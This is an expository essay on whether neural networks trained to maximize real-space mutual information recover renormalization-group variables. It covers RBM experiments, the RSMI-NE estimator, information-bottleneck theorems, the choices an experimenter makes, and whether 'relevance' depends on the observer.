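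De Mello Koch and colleagues used trained RBMs to generate new Ising configurations and measured their correlations. The spin correlations were consistent with the exact scaling dimension of 1/8, but the estimates for the energy, whose exact dimension is 1, did not converge. The researchers concluded that the RBM's patterns match those of RG at the largest scales but differ at shorter ones.

An RBM with few hidden units models the dimer samples best by using those units on the planted pairs, even though the mutual information between such a pair and an environment beyond the buffer is zero. If two spins always agree, a model that treats them as independent gives their configuration a probability of 1/4 when the true value is 1/2. Representing the pair therefore raises the log-likelihood by $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, in every sample. Pairs are also the better use of few units because the same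 pairs recur in all the samples, while the arrangement of the dimers keeps changing.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel saw this when they trained standard RBMs on these samples. With few hidden units, the filters picked out the pairs. An RG step based on these filters would discard all the dimers and keep unrelated pairs. The remaining hidden units responded to dimers only when there were enough units to cover every pair, and even then they favored patterns close to the columns, whose average field is zero. The conflict between the two objectives does not appear in the Ising model, because agreement between neighbors is both the strongest local pattern and the one that extends over long distances.

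This refutes the general claim that training a network to reproduce its data makes it perform RG, though some deep networks may still do something similar.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) took the opposite position to Mehta and Schwab. They argued that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning (learning without labels), because RG makes sense only after somebody has specified the features of interest. For example, temperature is nearly all one needs to know about a liquid if one has already chosen to ask whether it will burn a finger. Koch-Janusz and Ringel accept that reproducing data will not in general yield an RG step, but they reply that a network's objective is a free choice and that mutual information with the environment needs no labels. They are right about labels, but choosing that objective is arguably a way of specifying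 the features of interest, so their reply does not answer the more important half of the objection.

### A faster estimator

The original algorithm was too slow for all but simple systems. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version called RSMI-NE that runs several orders of magnitude faster. It estimates mutual information using a matching problem, without modelling the probabilities of the block and environment.

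Take $K$ samples, and from each one compute the block's summary $h_j$ and record the environment $e_j$. A second network, the critic, gives every possible pairing a score $f(h,e)$. For any critic at all,

$$I(h;E)\ \ge\ \mathbb E\left[\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln\frac{e^{f(h_j,e_j)}}{\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f(h_i,e_j)}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over many such batches. The logarithm is large when an environment's true partner outscores the summaries from other samples. If summary and environment are independent, no critic can tell true pairs from false ones and the bound cannot rise above zero. The bound also cannot exceed $\ln K$, but this does no harm here. With $K=100$ the ceiling is 4.6 nats, while a single binary summary can carry at most 0.69.

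Training adjusts the critic and the filter at the same time to increase a single estimate of mutual information. Adjusting the critic tightens the estimate, while adjusting the filter increases the mutual information itself.

The summary should be a spin, because a real number could carry far more than one bit. This makes training difficult, since training by small steps needs a slope and a jump from down to up has none. Gökmen and colleagues used a known method, the Gumbel-softmax, which adds a particular kind of random noise to the logarithms of the probabilities of "up" and "down". Choosing the larger of the two results would give an exact random draw from those probabilities. The method replaces this choice with a smooth function and gradually sharpens its output during training until it is almost binary.

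A training run on 20,000 samples of an Ising antiferromagnet, in which neighboring spins tend to point in opposite directions, took 35 seconds. At low temperature, the trained filter is the checkerboard sum, which is the antiferromagnet's order parameter.

The single binary output forces the network to compress. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), penalizing the information that the summary keeps about its own block can also force compression, which turns the method into a form of information bottleneck.

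### What many runs reveal

Speed made it possible to repeat the optimization across a whole range of temperatures. For the Ising ferromagnet below the critical temperature, the best summary carries exactly one bit about the environment however wide the buffer, as the low-temperature fixed point would lead one to expect. Well above the critical temperature, the information vanishes exponentially as the buffer widens. The filters change too. They are uniform in the cold phase, concentrated on the block's edge near the critical temperature, and random in the hot phase. (The algorithm always returns some filter, even when there is nothing to find, so the amount of information needs checking as well.)

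Slightly above or below the critical temperature, a narrow buffer gives the edge filter. As the buffer widens, the filter becomes uniform below the critical temperature and random above it. This change is the RG flow away from the critical point, obtained without iterating any RG step.

Gökmen and colleagues also studied dimers that prefer to lie side by side. Below a temperature of about 0.65 in the model's units, these dimers settle into one of four columnar arrangements. In this phase, two binary summaries together carry two bits, enough to identify the arrangement. One alone carries one bit, and a third adds nothing. The data thus determine the number of macroscopic variables. Above that temperature the order disappears, but the information falls off only as a power of the buffer width, unlike in a hot magnet.

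Training starts from random weights, so separate runs can return different filters. Gökmen and colleagues ran the optimization 500 times at each temperature and analyzed the resulting filters as a data set. In the ordered phase, some runs returned a filter that distinguishes horizontal columns from vertical ones. Just above the transition, this filter no longer appeared, which shows that the two orientations had become equivalent. At intermediate temperatures, the filters were mixtures of simpler types. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, recovered these simpler types from a range of temperatures where no run had produced them in pure form.

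At high temperature the runs return pairs of electric-field components, rotated by every possible angle, and the retained information is the same at every angle. A square grid looks the same only after quarter turns, so this continuous symmetry is not visible in the microscopic rules. It is a symmetry of the large-scale theory of the dimers, where theorists had already derived it.

The runs all find the same space of good summaries, but the axes within it differ from run to run. Nothing about hot dimers makes the horizontal and vertical components of the field a better pair of variables than the two diagonal ones. If macroscopic variables are objective, in the sense that they belong to the system, then in cases like this only the space is objective, not any particular pair of variables.

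A companion paper, *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021), identifies the filters of the ordered phase with the quantities of lowest scaling dimension in the dimers' field theory. *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning* (2026) applied RSMI-NE to three models at their critical points. The researchers imposed the symmetry of the summary in advance, so the networks did not have to learn it.

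### A test out of equilibrium

RSMI-NE does not require the samples to come from an energy function, so Gökmen and colleagues tried it on a model defined only by rules for moving mass. Units of mass sit on a ring of 256 sites. Either a single unit hops to a neighboring site or everything on a site moves together. When whole piles move often enough, a sizable share of the mass collects on one site.

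At every rate Gökmen and colleagues tried, the best filter measured the average mass in the block, so the transition was visible in the amount of information rather than in the choice of variable. The amount leveled off at different values in the two phases, with a slight peak between them. This is a modest success on a system that quickly reaches a steady state, and they note that there is not yet an equivalent here of the theory that explains the filters in equilibrium. They suggest that systems far from equilibrium may need a buffer in time as well as in space, to screen out short-lived correlations.

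## What the mutual-information criterion provably selects

Networks trained to maximize real-space mutual information found the expected variables in magnets and dimers. Two theorems give better grounds than these few successes for thinking that the method works in general. Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that if a summary keeps all the information a block contains about its environment, the new spins interact in a simple way. Gordon and colleagues proved that when the buffer is wide, the most informative feature of a block is its quantity of lowest scaling dimension. Practical coarse-grainings only partly meet the conditions of these theorems.

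Below, $V$ stands for the spins in a block, $H$ for the block's summary and $E$ for its environment.

### Why a good summary keeps interactions short

Cut a chain of spins into blocks long enough that only neighboring blocks interact. Pick one block, treat its two neighbors as the buffer, and split the environment into a left part $E_L$ and a right part $E_R$. Suppose the summary retains everything, so that $I(H;E)=I(V;E)$. The argument then runs as follows:

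1. Interactions are short-range, so any influence between $E_L$ and $E_R$ has to pass through the block. Once $V$ is fixed, the two sides are independent.
2. $H$ depends only on $V$. The information that $V$ would add about $E$ for someone who already has $H$ is therefore $I(V;E)-I(H;E)$, which is zero.
3. Fixing $H$ therefore gives the environment the same probabilities as fixing $V$, so the two sides are also independent once $H$ is fixed.
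4. Every other new spin depends only on its own block. The new spins to the left and right are therefore independent given $H$.
5. A direct coupling between the new spins on either side of $H$ would normally destroy that independence, so there is no such coupling, unless several effects happen to cancel exactly.

The new spins therefore interact only with their neighbors, as the blocks did. In two or more dimensions, the argument replaces the single block with a wall of blocks that divides the system in half. This requires the extra assumption that if each block's summary retains everything, the summaries of the whole wall do too. This assumption can fail in principle, because two blocks might jointly reveal something that neither reveals alone, but Lenggenhager and colleagues consider it reasonable for short-range interactions.

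### When one spin cannot hold everything

A single spin usually cannot retain all of this information. In a two-spin block on the Ising chain, each spin carries more information about its own side of the environment than the other spin does, and no one-bit summary preserves both. For a coupling of $K=0.1$ and one buffer spin on each side, Lenggenhager and colleagues' formulas imply that decimation keeps about half of the block's information about its environment, while the majority rule keeps about 30%.

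Decimation therefore falls far short of the theorem's condition, yet it produces a chain with only nearest-neighbor couplings, so perfect retention is sufficient but not necessary for short-range interactions.

Lenggenhager and colleagues call the impossibility of perfect retention a superficial problem, because maximizing the retained information still finds the best rule available. But this helps only if interactions become simpler as the retained information rises, which they have not proved in general. They checked it on the Ising chain by varying the weights on the two spins and expanding the new couplings in powers of $K$. Among rules that depend strongly on the spins, couplings between second neighbors and among four spins disappeared at decimation, where the retained information peaked.

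Even on the chain, a simple result does not guarantee that the rule retained the most information. The four-spin coupling also vanishes by accident for some rules that retain less information. In a block of three spins, keeping the middle spin gives exactly the same new chain as keeping an end spin, though the middle spin carries less information about the environment.

Decimation retains more information about the environment than the majority rule on the chain, but less in two dimensions. As an extreme case, suppose the two spins of a block on the chain are independent, and each copies the environment on its own side. Their sum carries 1.5 bits about the environment, compared with 1 bit for either spin alone. But when the sum is zero, the majority rule sets the block spin by a coin flip, which reduces the information to 0.5 bits. Decimation keeps one of the two spins, so it retains 1 bit.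 In two dimensions, the spins of a block all border the same connected environment, so they are more like repeated measurements of one thing, and averaging them reduces the noise.

Lenggenhager and colleagues confirmed this in a small model with four block spins coupled to one environment variable. The majority rule retained more information than decimation at every coupling strength they tried. A rule that used only three of the four spins did equally well, so even in this model more than one rule reached the maximum.

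### Impurities and long-range dependence

Real materials have impurities, so the interaction strengths, or couplings, vary from place to place. Lenggenhager and colleagues proved that on a chain, if the best rule for a block retains all the information the block has about its environment, changing the couplings in the environment does not change that rule. Two physicists studying the same block inside different samples would then arrive at the same variable. This supports the idea that the variable belongs to the system, but only when the rule retains all of that information.

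They also proved that such a rule does not create correlations between the couplings on either side of a block. To test imperfect retention, they checked every pattern of present and missing bonds in a chain of 16 spins. Neighboring new couplings were independent exactly where the retained information was highest, which was again at decimation. The couplings are independent there because each one depends only on the two old bonds it replaces.

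A system can also have a simple large-scale description without the independence that the theorem relies on. In *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, Chen (2026) constructed a model in which distant regions remain dependent even given the state of the wide buffer between them. This holds at every finite, nonzero temperature, yet the RG flow leads to the infinite-temperature fixed point, where all sites are independent.

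### The information bottleneck

A theorem about the range of interactions does not identify the variable that the criterion selects. For that, Gordon and colleagues turned to the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek had introduced as a general method of compression. It looks for the rule $P(H\mid V)$ that minimizes

$$I(V;H)-\beta\, I(H;E).$$

The first term penalizes storing information about the block, and the second rewards information about the environment. $\beta$ is the maximum number of bits about the block worth storing for each bit about the environment.

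When $\beta$ is 1 or less, a blank summary is optimal. $H$ cannot contain more information about the environment than about the block, so the expression is never negative, and a blank summary makes it zero. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) notes that one can equivalently fix a storage budget and maximize $I(H;E)$ within it.

Above 1, one might expect the summary to fill up gradually. In fact, it stays blank until $\beta$ reaches a threshold. Take a block with one spin $v$ and an environment with one spin $e$, each up half the time, and let their correlation be $c$. Let the summary be a spin whose correlation with $v$ is a small number $m$, so that its correlation with $e$ is $mc$. Two spins with a small correlation $r$ share about $r^2/2$ nats, so the quantity to minimize is approximately

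$$\tfrac12 m^2\,(1-\beta c^2).$$

The optimal summary is independent of $v$ until $\beta$ exceeds $1/c^2$, which is 4 for a correlation of 0.5. A block with many features has a series of thresholds, and at each one the summary starts to depend on another feature. Gordon and colleagues compare these changes to phase transitions. Just above the first threshold, the strength of the summary's dependence on the block grows as the square root of the distance from the threshold, much as magnetization does in the simplest theories of magnets.

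### The first feature has the lowest scaling dimension

Gordon and colleagues placed the block, buffer and environment end to end along a cylinder. The cylinder has $L$ sites around its circumference, and the buffer is $L_B$ rings long. The transfer matrix gives the statistical weight of each pair of spin configurations on neighbouring rings. Its eigenvectors correspond to quantities whose correlations shrink by a fixed factor with every ring. At a critical point, on a wide cylinder, this factor is $e^{-2\pi\Delta/L}$, where $\Delta$ is the quantity's scaling dimension (written $x$ earlier).

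After a long buffer, the quantity with the lowest scaling dimension dominates, because its correlations have shrunk the least. The probability of a block configuration $v$, given an environment configuration $e$, becomes

$$P(v\mid e)\approx P(v)\,\big[1+\epsilon\, r_v r_e\big],\qquad \epsilon=e^{-2\pi\Delta L_B/L}.$$

Here $r_v$ is a number that depends only on the block's ring nearest the buffer, and $r_e$ is its counterpart in the environment. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is $\epsilon$. For the Ising model, $r_v$ measures the magnetization of the ring. The block contains information about the environment only through $r_v$, so the best summary depends on $r_v$ alone.

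The threshold follows as in the two-spin example, with $\epsilon$ in place of $c$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta_c}=\epsilon^2=e^{-4\pi\Delta L_B/L}.$$

In the critical two-dimensional Ising model, the spin has scaling dimension $\Delta=1/8$ and the energy has $\Delta=1$. With a buffer as long as the circumference, $1/\beta_c$ is $e^{-\pi/2}\approx 0.21$ for the spin, which puts its threshold at about 4.8. For the energy, $1/\beta_c$ is $e^{-4\pi}\approx 3.5\times 10^{-6}$, so tracking it is worthwhile only when $\beta$ is in the hundreds of thousands. A longer buffer widens this gap but never reverses the order, because a lower scaling dimension always means a lower threshold.

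To check the theory, Gordon and colleagues used a critical Ising cylinder only three sites around, with a buffer of nine rings. It was small enough for them to calculate all the probabilities exactly and feed them to a general-purpose bottleneck algorithm. The exact eigenvalues predict a threshold of 146.345, and the algorithm's summary stopped being blank between 146.340 and 146.350. The summary tracked the magnetization at the block's edge, as predicted. (The formula with the scaling dimension gives 111 for this cylinder, because it is accurate only for large circumferences.)

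This equivalence is the strongest support for the premise that different methods agree. According to the proof, they agree because the wide buffer filters out short-range quantities, as it did in the spin-chain example.

Real-space mutual information (RSMI) is a limiting case of the bottleneck. It places no penalty on stored information, which corresponds to letting $\beta$ go to infinity, but it fixes how many values the summary can take. The bottleneck adds features one at a time as $\beta$ rises, whereas the RSMI algorithms search directly for the best summary of a given size. With a wide buffer, a single output spin should follow the sign of $r_v$.

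### How symmetries pass to the summary

Gordon and colleagues proved that the best summary of a block respects the symmetries of the whole system. If a transformation of the system leaves the probabilities unchanged, as flipping every spin does in an Ising magnet, then applying it to the block only relabels the values of the best summary. Their proof covers values of $\beta$ up to the second threshold, assumes that the summary can take enough values, and excludes finely tuned coincidences. They conjecture that the result holds at every $\beta$.

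The criterion is also unaffected by symmetries that come only from how the system is described. Suppose we write each Ising spin as the product of two auxiliary spins. Flipping both auxiliary spins at a site leaves their product unchanged, so this description has an extra symmetry at every site. The best summary stays the same under these flips, but it still changes sign when all the original spins flip.

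A summary with too few values, however, can break a real symmetry. Gordon and colleagues give an example in which the block and the environment each take one of four values, arranged in a circle. Given the block's value, the environment is equally likely to have that value or either of the next two around the circle. A binary summary sorts the block's four values into two groups. Splitting them evenly, as the symmetry suggests, retains at most 0.057 nats, while putting one value in a group of its own retains 0.085 nats. Any of the four values can be the one grouped alone, so the system determines the best kind of summary but leaves four equally good versions of it. A summary with four values removes the problem, and Gordon and colleagues advise choosing the smallest size beyond which the bottleneck score stops improving.

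### What the proofs assume

Both theorems assume short-range interactions. Without them, a block would not separate the regions on either side of it, and the transfer matrix could not proceed ring by ring. The bottleneck theorem also assumes that one quantity has a lower scaling dimension than all the others. The two components of the electric field in the dimer model have the same scaling dimension by symmetry, so the theorem in this form does not single out either one.

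Field theory is needed only to interpret the result. Away from the critical point, the transfer matrix still has eigenvalues and the bottleneck still selects the quantity whose correlations along the cylinder decay most slowly, but that quantity has no scaling dimension.

The buffer must be wide enough for one quantity to dominate. In the critical Ising model, a buffer as long as the circumference is ample because the energy's factor is so small. But the original network experiments used small blocks on a plane, surrounded by buffers of only a site or two. Neither theorem covers that case, since one requires a wider buffer and the other requires more information than a single spin retains. The theorems therefore make the experimental results unsurprising but don't strictly imply them.

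Finally, both theorems take the distant environment as the target from the outset. The importance of the target is clearest for Gaussian variables, for which the bottleneck has an exact solution. In *Gaussian Information Bottleneck and the Non-Perturbative Renormalization Group*, Adam Kline and Stephanie Palmer work with any finite set of variables $X$ and a target $Y$ that are jointly Gaussian. The best summary consists of linear combinations of $X$, called modes, plus noise. If a fraction $\lambda_i$ of a mode's variance remains once $Y$ is known, that mode enters the summary at

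$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{1-\lambda_i}.$$

For a single pair of variables with correlation $c$, this is again $1/c^2$.

Kline and Palmer also show that two of these compressions in a row amount to one larger optimal compression, just as two RG steps make one larger step. The values of $b=\beta/(\beta-1)$ for successive compressions multiply, like the factors by which RG steps enlarge the unit of length. For example, two compressions at $\beta=2$ each have $b=2$, so together they equal a single compression with $b=4$, or $\beta=4/3$. None of this requires the variables to have positions in space.

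The structure of RG thus survives without any notion of distance, but the choice of target determines what counts as large-scale. Kline and Palmer illustrate this with a fluctuating field driven by a random source, taking the source as the target. When the source is equally strong at every wavelength, the bottleneck favors long waves, as RG does. When the source is much stronger at short wavelengths, the bottleneck discards long waves first, although they note that this case is hard to interpret for a truly continuous field. With other sources, the favored modes are not waves.

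Gökmen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures*, applied the criterion to promoters, the stretches of DNA that control when a gene is active. They replaced the environment with the gene's activity, which biologists care about directly, and compressed thousands of mutated versions of a promoter into a few binary variables chosen to be as informative as possible about that activity. In a five-letter toy promoter where only a mutation at the fourth letter reduces activity, a variable that tracks that letter carries 0.72 bits about activity, and a variable that tracks any other letter carries 0.07. On data from *E. coli*, the method recovered known sites where regulatory proteins bind.

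Those sites are macroscopic variables that a cell's machinery uses, and the method finds them without being given their locations. But they depend on the bacterium's surroundings as well as the promoter. For example, a site where a protein represses the gene may dominate when the cell grows on glucose but have no detectable effect under oxidative stress.

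## Choices the experimenter still makes

Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave their networks neither the energy function nor any hint about block spins or electric fields, and they describe their algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the system. The experimenter still had to decide what to record, where to draw the blocks and what to reward, and some of these decisions change the variable the algorithm finds.

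### What to record and what to sample

Percolation shows how much can depend on how the data are recorded. Each site of a square grid holds a particle with probability $p$, independently of every other site, and particles on neighboring sites belong to the same cluster. A large grid almost certainly has a cluster connecting opposite sides when $p$ is above about 0.593, and almost certainly has none when $p$ is below that threshold. This is a phase transition with its own critical exponents. But because the sites are independent, a block shares zero information with any environment at every $p$, so an RSMI network trained on the raw grid would find nothing.

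The experimenter could instead record the same configurations by flipping one coin per cluster, writing the result ($+1$ or $-1$) on each of the cluster's sites, and writing 0 on empty sites. Marks in different clusters are independent, so the average product of two sites' marks equals the probability that one cluster contains both. At the threshold, that probability falls off only as a power of the distance between the sites, so the data contain long-range correlations that the network can detect. But only someone who already suspected that connectivity matters would record the data this way.

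Many changes of notation are harmless. For example, reversing the meaning of "up" on alternate sites of an antiferromagnet changes the best filter from a checkerboard to a uniform one, but the filter still measures the same physical quantity. Re-encodings that mix distant sites, as dualities do, can have larger effects.

The choice of samples also affects the filter. The best filter for a magnet or a dimer model changes with temperature, but this doesn't conflict with premise (2), because a hot magnet and a cold one are different systems. The choice of lattice size is harder to reconcile with the premise. For dimers that prefer to lie side by side, Gökmen and colleagues found filters just above the transition that mixed two quantities with similar scaling dimensions. They attribute the mixing to the finite lattice, and expect the more relevant quantity to dominate on an infinite one.

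Experimenters can also use prior knowledge to choose the range of samples. In *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation*, Alvez, Camagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network on configurations close to the percolation threshold, and used the known threshold and a known exponent to decide how close. Researchers studying an unfamiliar system would have to scan for that range first.

### Dimers on a quasicrystal

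On a square grid, square blocks are the obvious choice. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes RSMI as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems, where blocks are much alike. A harder case is the Ammann-Beenker tiling, a pattern of squares and narrow rhombi that covers the plane without repeating periodically. It models a quasicrystal, a solid with long-range order but no repeating unit.

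The tiling does resemble itself at larger scales. Joining certain of its vertices gives another Ammann-Beenker tiling, with edges $1+\sqrt2\approx2.4$ times as long. Physicists had conjectured that arrangements of dimers on the tiling's edges, with exactly one dimer at every vertex, also look alike at different scales. Gökmen, Biswas and colleagues used RSMI to test this in *Compression theory for inhomogeneous systems* (2023).

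They first covered the tiling with four types of block, each centered on a vertex of the enlarged tiling, where three, four, five or eight of the longer edges meet. The environment was a ring of the tiling some distance from the block, between 9 and 24 edges from its center at the smaller of the two scales they studied in detail. A network then compressed the dimers in each block into a string of binary digits, each given by the sign of a weighted sum over the block's edges.

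Gökmen and colleagues set the length of the string by adding digits until the retained information stopped rising. It stopped rising at four digits for blocks with eight-fold centers and at two for blocks with three-fold centers. Replacing the weighted sums with nonlinear networks did not increase the information.

Four digits allow 16 codes, but the eight-fold blocks used only eight of them, each with probability 1/8. The eight codes form a ring in which neighbors differ by one digit, and rotating the block by 45 degrees moves every code one place around the ring. The summary therefore gives a direction along one of the eight longer edges. In the three-fold blocks, three codes likewise correspond to three edges.

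The hands of neighboring blocks are tightly linked. When a three-fold block's hand points at its eight-fold neighbor, the neighbor's hand almost always points back, and when it points elsewhere, the neighbor's hand never points toward it. Each block thus pairs with exactly one neighbor, so the pairs obey the same rule as the original dimers, and their longer-range correlations match too. The same pattern appeared at a larger scale, where the biggest blocks contained 2,760 edges. This confirmed the conjecture across three scales, using summaries that no one had guessed beforehand.

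The code length probably depends on the form of the network as well as on the system. Eight equally likely states have an entropy of 3 bits, so a suitable code of three binary digits could label them without loss. Yet three digits did worse than four in the experiment, probably because of the form of the filters. If the eight states lie around a circle and each digit cuts the circle in half through its center, three cuts make only six sectors, while four make eight. On this reading, the eight states and their ring arrangement are properties of the system, but the need for a fourth digit comes from the network's form.

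### Blocks and buffers

The blocks came from the known geometry of the tiling. To test how much this mattered, Gökmen and colleagues repeated the analysis with blocks that contained everything within a fixed number of edges of the center. They found the same clock variables and the same pairing, so the exact shape of a block matters little. But they still centered the new blocks on the known eight-fold vertices and chose the blocks' size to match the known scaling.

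The clock variables did depend on size, appearing when the enlarged tiling was two or four steps up from the original. With one or three steps, the three-fold blocks retained only about half as much information, and their summaries did not form a three-state clock. Failed training probably does not explain the difference, because the four-step case succeeded despite having many more edges than the three-step case and being harder to compute. A researcher who tried only the one-step enlargement would have missed the result, but trying several sizes could have revealed that some retained twice as much information. Knowing the right size in advance was therefore convenient but perhaps not necessary.

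In a second experiment, Gökmen and colleagues used a system with no natural blocks. They built an irregular network whose vertices fall into two groups, with edges only between the groups, and then rewired a small part of it. On each vertex they put a spin that tends to point opposite to its neighbors. At low temperature, the spins in one group should point up and those in the other down. Each block consisted of all vertices within a set distance of a center, and one binary digit was enough. With up to 7.5% of the network's faces rewired, the filter gave the two groups opposite signs, although the algorithm was not given the group of any vertex. More rewiring made the division less accurate. The method can work without a known tiling, but it still needs a definition of distance.

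That notion also defines the buffer. Just above the Ising magnet's critical temperature, changing the buffer from narrow to wide turns the filter found from the same samples from an edge filter into a random one, so buffer width can change the variable found. Buffer width also affects precision. Gökmen and colleagues found that the ratio of the weights on a block's edge to those in its interior peaks near the critical temperature, and that the peak sharpens as the buffer widens.

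### The summary and the networks

For hot dimers on a square grid, one binary variable retains half as much information as two. A third adds nothing, since its filter is a combination of the first two. An experimenter who allows too few variables therefore misses part of the answer, but allowing extra ones only adds computing time. It also matters little whether the variables are binary. Gökmen and colleagues obtained the same electric-field filters for hot dimers without this constraint, although binary variables make the search easier at low temperature, where the task is to tell four arrangements apart.

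The form of the network can matter more. Most of these experiments used a weighted sum followed by a threshold, which cannot represent every property of a block. Suppose two block spins are independent and equally likely to be up or down, and a distant spin is up when they agree and down when they disagree. The product of the two block spins carries one full bit about the distant spin. The sign of a weighted sum carries none, because flipping both block spins reverses the sign but leaves the distant spin unchanged. Moving the threshold away from zero recovers at most 0.31 bits. Gökmen and colleagues note that some systems may need deeper networks. Nonlinear networks gave no improvement on the quasicrystal, but that result covers only one system.

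The choice of mutual information estimator has so far affected only speed and precision. The original algorithm used restricted Boltzmann machines and the later one used a critic network, but both found block spins in the Ising model and electric fields in the dimer model. Gökmen and colleagues also report that their results do not depend on the details of the critic's architecture.

An estimator with a low ceiling could produce a false plateau, making a summary look complete too early. The quasicrystal study used batches of 1,000 samples, which put the ceiling at about 10 bits. Four binary digits can carry at most 4 bits, so the ceiling did not cause the plateau in that study.

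### Rival objectives

Of the experimenter's choices, the objective matters most to premise (2). In *Machine Learning Holographic Mapping by Neural Network Renormalization Group*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2019) judge a coarse-graining by the variables it discards. At each step, their invertible network turns four variables into one that it passes up to the next scale and three that an ordinary RG step would discard. The aim is for the discarded variables to share as little information with one another as possible, so that they look like independent noise.

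This objective is closely related to RSMI. Take neighboring regions $A$ and $B$, with kept variables $A'$ and $B'$ and discarded variables $a$ and $b$. If the discarded variables are independent of the kept ones, the information that the regions share splits into two parts:

$$I(A;B)=I(A';B)+I(a;b).$$

The system fixes the left-hand side, so keeping more information about the neighboring region is the same as leaving less information among the discarded variables. Zhao, Fogler and You (2025) cite this result in *Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* as an equivalence between the two principles. But the equivalence holds only if information does not leak between scales, and Hu and colleagues present it as a special case of their broader principle.

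They also point out that the data alone do not determine the map. If the discarded variables may have any distribution, every invertible map fits the system equally well, because a change in the distribution can offset any change in the map. The network learns something like an RG step only because the researchers require the discarded variables to look like noise.

Zhao and colleagues applied the same objective to a chain in which each site holds a real number and neighboring values tend to be close. The exact solution is decimation, in which the network keeps every second site. Each discarded variable is the difference between a dropped site's value and a weighted sum of its two neighbors' values. These differences are pure noise, independent of the kept sites.

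RSMI gives a different answer here. Suppose neighboring sites have a correlation of 0.8, each block contains two sites, and one buffer site lies on each side of it. The average of the two sites then has 0.41 nats of mutual information with the environment, the most of any weighted sum of the two, while either site alone has 0.36. The equivalence fails because each discarded variable uses a site from the next block, whereas the derivation treats each region separately. The disagreement is mild, since correlations of the block average and of the decimated site fade at the same rate with distance.

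Zhao and colleagues studied the two-dimensional $\phi^4$ model, which is related to the Ising model but has a real number at each site instead of a spin. The kept variable was close to a local average, and the discarded ones resembled differences between nearby sites. The estimated exponent $\nu$ was 0.885, compared with the exact value of 1, probably because the coarse lattices were only 2 by 2 sites. The method learned the averaging rule, but it relied on the energy function and on the assumption that the coarse-grained system would have an energy function of the same form.

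Hou and You (2023), in *Machine Learning Renormalization Group for Statistical Physics*, trained a "student" network to match a "teacher" network instead of optimizing mutual information. The teacher describes four corner spins joined through four hidden spins. The student must reproduce the statistics of the corner spins with a single hidden spin, which becomes the coarse-grained variable. The researchers supply the dimension of the system, its symmetries and how each spin changes under them.

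When the hidden spin has one component, Hou and You estimate the critical coupling of their lattice as 0.82, against an exact value of 0.764. With three or four components, the estimate is closer and the lowest scaling dimension approaches 1/8. Hou and You say that their objective does not conflict with RSMI. But they tested it only on Ising magnets, and it rewards reproducing local statistics, which led standard RBMs to pick out the planted pairs in the dimer samples.

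For percolation, Alvez and colleagues chose what the network should predict. They labeled each configuration by whether a cluster crosses the grid, and trained a network to predict the label by applying one coarse-graining rule repeatedly. The network was trained on grids up to 64 sites wide and still worked on grids 1,024 sites wide. A standard network did about as well on the training sizes but much worse on larger ones, so the form of the network mattered here too. The crossing probabilities predicted with the repeated rule gave $\nu\approx1.34$, close to the exact 4/3, while the fluctuations of the learned variables gave a less accurate 1.42. Those variables also separated six patterns of connection between the sides of the grid, although the labels distinguished only two outcomes.

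In a second task, on samples from the same model, the network had to mark the sites of the largest cluster. It did better when trained on this task from scratch than when it reused the coarse-graining learned for the crossing task, so which coarse-graining worked better depended on the task.

### Settings and questions

One sign that a choice is a harmless setting rather than a substantive one is that the retained information can guide it. More binary digits, a more flexible network and larger batches never lower the best achievable value and eventually stop raising it, so an experimenter can increase them until nothing changes. Block shape also seems to be mostly a harmless setting, though the evidence from the quasicrystal is limited.

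This test can't be used to choose the buffer width. Narrowing the buffer enlarges the environment, so the retained information is always highest with no buffer, and maximizing it would remove the feature that selects long-range variables. The test also can't be used to choose between objectives, because each has its own score, or to decide whether to record particles or clusters. These choices determine the problem the network is given. Block size partly does too, though trying several sizes can reveal which ones work.

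Premise (2) is therefore true in a narrower form. The procedure can find an order parameter without being given the energy function or a description of the order. But the experimenter still has to specify what to record, what counts as far away, and what the summary should be informative about.

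## Whether relevance presupposes an interest in large distances

Physicists reward an RSMI network for information about distant spins, and RG theory ranks perturbations by how their effects change as the unit of length grows. Both procedures seem to start from a preference for large distances. A critic can turn this into an objection to premise (4), the claim that macroscopic variables belong to the system and not to the observer:

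1. A perturbation is relevant if its effect grows as the description moves to larger scales.
2. Somebody has to choose that direction, and the choice expresses an interest in large scales.
3. Relevance therefore depends on that interest, and observers with other interests could rank the same variables differently.

Gordon and colleagues describe relevance both as defined by the system and as relative to a task, so both sides can quote them, but the order of their reasoning favors the critic. They needed an environment that would make the information bottleneck retain exactly what is relevant in RG theory, and they adopted the one that earlier RSMI papers had postulated, which consists of distant spins. Those spins are part of the system, but physicists chose them as the variables to retain information about.

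### The exponents and the label

Premise (1) is true by definition, but premise (2) overstates how free the choice of direction is, because nobody can undo a coarse-graining. Still, the direction is not always the same. In fully developed turbulence, energy enters at a large scale, such as the width of an obstacle in a stream, and passes to smaller and smaller eddies. Lesne notes in *Regularization, renormalization, and renormalization groups* that physicists studying this case sum out the large scales and follow the renormalization flow toward small ones.

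Stating the exponents does not require choosing a direction or changing the unit of length. In a nearly critical magnet, a weak perturbation with exponent $y$ changes the correlation between two spins $r$ sites apart by a fraction roughly proportional to $r^y$, as long as $r$ is well below the correlation length. (For a magnetic field the power is $2y$, because reversing the field cannot change the correlation.) In two dimensions, a temperature deviation therefore has about ten times as much effect at 100 sites as at 10, while the effect of the square grid's preferred directions is a hundred times smaller.

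Someone interested in short distances can use the same exponents to conclude that the grid matters more at shorter distances. They would disagree with someone interested in large distances about which perturbation is important, but both would measure the same exponents. So premise (3) is right about the label "relevant" but wrong about the exponents used to assign it.

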